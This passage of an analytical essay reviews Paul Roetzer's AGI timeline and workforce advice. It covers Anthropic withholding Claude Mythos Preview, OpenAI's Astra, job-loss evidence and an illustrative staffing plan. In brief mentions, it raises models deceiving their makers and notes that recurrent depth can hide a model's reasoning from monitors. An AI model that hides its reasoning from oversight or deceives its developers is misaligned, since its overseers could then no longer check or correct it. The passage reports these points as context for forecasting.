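Roetzer discussed the launch the next morning in episode 237, before he had access to the model. He spent little time on whether it was AGI. He read out a comment from Wade Foster, the head of Zapier, who said that some people would call it AGI and added, "It's not, but it's a bigger leap than we expected." Roetzer said his own first reaction was "dread over excitement", which he had not felt at any earlier release. OpenAI was advertising that Astra could do anything a person does on a computer, and he thought few people outside Silicon Valley wanted that. He had long told audiences that the change would be more of a slope than a cliff,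 but he now felt that the slope was nearing the cliff.

Roetzer gave his "20 to 30%" chance of AGI by the end of the decade only as an example of odds that would justify planning, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast.

The other forecast was that within two years some lab would finish training a model and decide it was too dangerous to release. This came true in just over a year, when Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In episode 209 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, Kaput said the model had turned weaknesses in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the previous Claude model. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first.

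Roetzer had named Anthropic as a lab that would hold back a model. He was less accurate about the reason, because he had imagined a model too deceptive for its makers to control. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, though it said the model's rare lapses could be very concerning. It mainly feared what other people would do with the model. Some skeptics thought Anthropic restricted it because the company lacked the computing power to serve it widely. The restriction was partly temporary. By September the public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, but with stronger safeguards.

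### What could speed or slow progress

Roetzer's 2025 episode also lists what could change his dates. Progress could speed up with better algorithms, cheaper and more efficient computing, more chips and data centers, abundant energy, government money, stronger data security, quantum computing or a new scaling law. Factors that could slow it include shortages of chips or energy, a break in the supply chain that runs through Taiwan, an end to the scaling laws, models that deceive their makers, misuse, a disaster blamed on AI, and businesses finding too little value in AI. Copyright rulings, regulation, public revolt or a halt over catastrophic risks could also slow it. The lists are so broad that almost any outcome would fit them, so his ranking of the items is more informative.

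In 2024, Roetzer thought laws and politics were the most likely to slow AI progress, and he rated a public revolt as more likely to do so than most other factors. A year later, he ranked regulation and copyright much lower because he expected the Trump administration to protect the labs from both. The administration took OpenAI's side in *The New York Times*'s copyright case in 2026. He still rated public revolt "pretty high", along with a halt over catastrophic risks, and after Mythos he said that revolt was "absolutely picking up steam".

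Polls support Roetzer's view of the public mood. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Roetzer forecast that public anger could slow progress, and there is little sign of that yet. In the week of Astra's release, Google, Anthropic and Meta also released new models, while President Trump was publicly defending data centers against local opposition.

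Safety concerns have caused more delay than public opinion. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it added protections. In episode 237 Roetzer read out a report that OpenAI had improved Astra with recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times internally. He had expected algorithmic advances like this to speed up progress, but it also adds to safety concerns because it can hide some of the reasoning that people read to check whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI limited its use of the technique and, Axios reports, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor. Roetzer said that three months earlier he would have ruled out a pause in AI development. He now thought one might be "the best thing to happen" if the United States and China could agree to it, which he doubted.

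## Planning a business around the timeline

Altman's remark about 95% of marketing work had frightened many of Roetzer's listeners, so he attached a forecast about jobs to most stages of his timeline. In The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Reactions to Sam Altman’s Bombshell AI Quote, Enterprises Embrace Custom AI Models*, from March 2024, he expected headlines that year about mass layoffs that would look much smaller on closer inspection. One recent headline was about Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. He thought AI agents would start to visibly disrupt office work in 2025 and 2026. He expected companies to need fewer people for the same work from 2026 or 2027, and AGI to disrupt the whole workforce.

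A year later, in the Marketing AI Institute episode that introduced the 2025 timeline, Roetzer still expected layoffs only in certain industries and thought the media would exaggerate them. But he suspected technology companies of "quiet AI layoffs", cutting jobs because of AI but giving another reason. He guessed they would start admitting it by the end of 2025.

### The slogan he stopped using

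Roetzer used to tell his introductory classes that AI wouldn't replace marketers, but marketers who used AI would replace marketers who didn't. He had adapted the line from a 2018 Stanford report about radiologists. He stopped using it in March 2024 because he thought it would hold only for that year and perhaps the next. The line assumes that the number of jobs stays roughly the same. If five people with AI can do the work of ten, some of the five who lose their jobs may be very good with AI.

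He hasn't entirely given up the idea. In February 2026, in The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Something Big Is Happening, Claude Safety Risks, AI for Customer Success*, he promised people who embrace AI the "highest value and earning power and job stability". This is close to the old slogan, which he had expected to stop being true that year.

His hope for everyone else is entrepreneurship. In 2024 he wondered whether the United States might go from 25 million businesses to 150 million, since AI would let almost anyone start and run one. In 2025 he spoke of millions of small companies that might offset the lost jobs. The 150 million figure is hard to take literally, because the American labor force is about 170 million people and 125 million new businesses would mean nearly three for every four workers. He also expects these companies to need few employees, so most of the jobs they created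 would have to be their founders' own.

### From AI literacy to an AGI horizons team

Roetzer's first step for any company is AI literacy, which means teaching staff what the tools can do and how to use them. He says he can't work out the consequences for every industry himself, so people who know their own field have to do it. He also thinks companies often get little value from AI because their staff don't understand it. That is plausible, but unreliable tools can also be the cause, and more staff training wouldn't fix those.

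Roetzer himself raised another difficulty with training. In January 2026, The Artificial Intelligence Show covered a proposal by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, for a fund to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Roetzer asked, "What jobs are they training for?", since nobody seemed to know what jobs would look like in three to five years. The same question applies to his own courses, though a course on this year's tools can pay for itself long before then.

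The second step is an AI council, a group inside the company that runs pilot projects, writes rules for using AI responsibly and manages the changes in how people work. Roetzer has recommended councils since early 2023.

The next step is impact assessments, which estimate how AI will affect each role. Roetzer's free tool for this, JobsGPT, takes a job title and applies an "exposure key" to estimate how exposed the job is to AI now and how that will change as models improve. It can also suggest what a future version of the job might look like. In *Understanding The US Job Numbers And Why Anthropic's Economic Report Is Misleading*, the HR analyst Josh Bersin argues that exposure scores don't really reflect how AI transforms jobs and companies. He was criticizing Anthropic's research, but the objection applies to JobsGPT too. Two marketing managers may spend their weeks quite differently, so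 a company would do better to start from its own list of tasks than from job titles.

After the assessments, the company draws up a roadmap of AI projects and revises it as models improve. Roetzer plans his own business this way. In December 2025 he said on SmarterX's podcast that his five-year plan was about one page long because he expected to reinvent the company every six to 12 months.

The last step is to form an AGI horizons team, a small group of employees and outside advisers who follow progress toward AGI. They consider what it would mean for the company's industry, recruitment and staff development if the timeline were roughly right, and they prepare for several possible futures. The team looks like a developed version of the "frontier lab" Roetzer proposed in 2024, which would have brought together people from different disciplines to look one to three years ahead, or perhaps five,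 and model how customers might change. The 2025 version is more explicitly about AGI, and its outside advisers are meant to be more objective than employees.

A horizons team that relies on lab leaders' statements will repeat the weaknesses of Roetzer's timeline. He suggested a better source of evidence in December 2025, when he said companies should build tests from their own work and run them on each new model. A team could agree in advance that if a model passes, say, eight of its ten tests, the company will review its hiring plan.

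### An illustration with a ten-person marketing team

In an invented example, a marketing team has ten people who each work 40 hours a week. The team lists its tasks and marks the ones that current models can do about as well as an average employee. It then estimates how many hours of human work would remain, including time spent checking the results.

| Task | Hours a week now | Can current models do it at an average level? | Hours a week with AI |
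|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails, posts and web pages | 90 | Yes | 45 |
| Images, layouts and short videos | 50 | Yes | 30 |
| Reports and dashboards | 50 | Yes | 30 |
| Customer and competitor research | 40 | Partly | 30 |
| Setting up and running campaigns | 60 | Partly | 55 |
| Strategy and budgets | 40 | No | 40 |
| Meetings with sales staff, customers and suppliers | 70 | No | 70 |
| **Total** | **400** | | **300** |

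The saving is 25%, in the middle of the 20 to 30% that Roetzer used as an example in December 2025. It would be larger if nobody had to check the work. His company found that an AI research tool could do in 10 to 15 minutes what would probably have taken a person 10 to 15 hours, but he didn't feel able to use it in daily work until he had hired someone to verify the results.

Three hundred hours is a full week's work for seven and a half people, so the team needs eight. Suppose one person leaves each year from 2027 onward, and the team would need only four people with AGI. Suppose also that AGI arrives at the end of the year in question and the company takes two more years to reorganize around it.

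| Decision or result | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2030 | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff and test each new model on the task list? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the people who leave in 2027 and 2028? | No | No | No |
| Replace the person who leaves in 2029? | No | Yes, on a fixed-term contract | Yes, permanently |
| People needed at the end of 2029 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Surplus employees at the end of 2029 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

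The three plans are identical until 2029, so the company doesn't have to choose a date for AGI now. By then, its own tests will show how much more work the models can take over. If AGI comes in 2030, ordinary departures will have reduced the permanent staff to four by the end of 2032, when the company needs four. Only AGI in 2027 would leave it with people to retrain, move or lay off. Cutting to four today wouldn't be a way to avoid that, because the company still needs eight people until then.

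Longer commitments do depend on the date. A five-year contract with a design agency makes sense if AGI never comes but could be a waste if it comes in 2027, so the company might pay a little extra for the right to end the contract early. The example also relies on employees leaving. If nobody leaves, the company will have two employees too many at the end of 2029 even without AGI, and six too many if AGI comes in 2027. It will then have to cut jobs or find new work for the extra employees. Roetzer hopes companies will find new work.

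### What has happened to jobs

Roetzer's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were about right. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Blamed for Job Cuts and There’s Bigger Disruption Ahead* (2025) reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. American employers announced more than 1.1 million job cuts from January through November 2025 and attributed 54,694 of them, about 5%, to AI. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

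Roetzer, who suspected quiet layoffs, thought the Challenger figure was too low. It could just as easily be too high, since a company might rather tell investors that AI has made it more efficient than admit that its sales are weak. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that it is too soon to tell how much AI is to blame, even when companies publicly blame it. Bersin, in *Yes, AI Is Really Impacting The Job Market*, attributed most of the year's slowdown in American jobs to cost-cutting and economic uncertainty. But he thought the situation was changing as 2026 approached, with unemployment at 4.6%, up from 4.2% a year earlier.

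Roetzer became much more specific in December 2025, when he said he had a "very, very high degree of confidence" that AI would cause significant job disruption in early 2026, though he would love to be wrong. He expected that spring's graduates to have trouble finding work because they lack the experience to ask AI the right questions and judge its answers. He also expected companies to shed most of their middle managers over three to five years.

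In the same episode, Roetzer discussed how David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had used the Yale research to argue that fears about jobs were overblown. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, one of the researchers, had replied that Sacks was right about the short run but underestimated the later effects. Roetzer read her post aloud and said he couldn't have put it better. But Kinder had written that widespread upheaval was unlikely right away, and about twenty minutes earlier he had predicted significant disruption within months. He gave more weight to people in the labs, who see new models before anyone else. Early access helps them judge what a model can do, but it helps them much less in predicting how quickly an insurance company will reorganize its claims department.

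So far, the evidence from 2026 favors Kinder. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. In July, *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later* (Rogers, 2026) blamed hype for the jobs slump and argued that 88,000 AI-linked layoffs didn't amount to an apocalypse.

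In September, on The Artificial Intelligence Show, Roetzer predicted that something would make the threat to jobs obvious to everyone before the end of the year, as the Hugging Face break-in had done for AI security. On 1 December, Rike and Buchanan still described AI's effect on employment as "relatively muted". Still, one in seven of McKinsey's respondents reported a smaller workforce. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise, such as when a firm stops hiring graduates, so Roetzer could be right about young people even if the totals show little change.

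### Why AGI would not change every company at once

Roetzer's account of how slowly companies adopt AI explains the muted figures better than his job forecasts do. In March 2025 he said that some companies still hadn't worked out what to do with ChatGPT after more than two years. He expected AGI to spread gradually too, saying "it'll take a while once it gets here". He made the same point in February 2026 in response to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who thought AI was about to transform most work done on a screen. Roetzer agreed with much of the essay but thought Shumer had left out "human friction", the resistance of people who don't want to change how they work. He expected some companies to force the change by replacing unwilling staff, and many others to move more slowly.

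Later that month, the head of Microsoft's AI division predicted that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. According to Audible's summary of the podcast episode that discussed this forecast, *Microsoft AI CEO Predicts Job Automation in 18 Months, AI Productivity Evidence*, Roetzer had just spent weeks with executives and found that most companies had only given their teams access to AI. Survey data support his finding. In August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the accounting and consulting firm PwC found that 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often.

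This delay gives companies time to prepare, but some may have less than others. In September 2026 Roetzer expected large, established companies to avoid Astra's ability to operate a computer while start-ups used it to compete with them. He imagined a new company running seven agents all day to do the work of a hundred people. If he is right, an advertising agency whose clients can leave next month has much less time than a hospital or a regulated bank, even if its staff adopt AI just as slowly.

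### His interest in urgency

Roetzer's commercial interest in urgency is evident on his podcast, which advertises his companies' AI training and events. In the December 2025 episode, an advertisement for SmarterX's AI Academy ran about twenty minutes before he forecast that, within a year, anyone who wanted a job would need to be AI literate and "investing in that". The September 2026 episode in which he described his dread of Astra opened with promotions for an AI marketing course and MAICON.

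He has answered the charge more than once. After setting out the first timeline in March 2024, he said he wasn't trying to win listeners or sell recordings of a recent online event, and that he thought about these things in relation to his own family and business. He said he had no idea what the world would look like when his two children, then about 11 and 12, finished college. He also gives a lot away, including monthly introductory classes, newsletters and guides to using AI in particular departments. The marketing course, normally $499, was free to anyone who enrolled in September 2026.

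Roetzer is probably sincere, and some of what he says is bad for sales. In 2025 he told listeners who felt far behind that they weren't, because most companies were still at the start. But free classes also bring in customers, and he acknowledged that the free month led up to MAICON. That September, when he questioned New York City's ban on AI for younger pupils, some people on LinkedIn attacked his motives, and he stopped reading the replies. He told listeners that his daughter's high school didn't allow AI in class and that he was fine with that.

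His commercial interest matters most where his advice involves spending money. A company can set up a council, list its tasks and test a few models on them for little more than the price of some subscriptions. It will then have a better idea of which training, if any, is worth buying.
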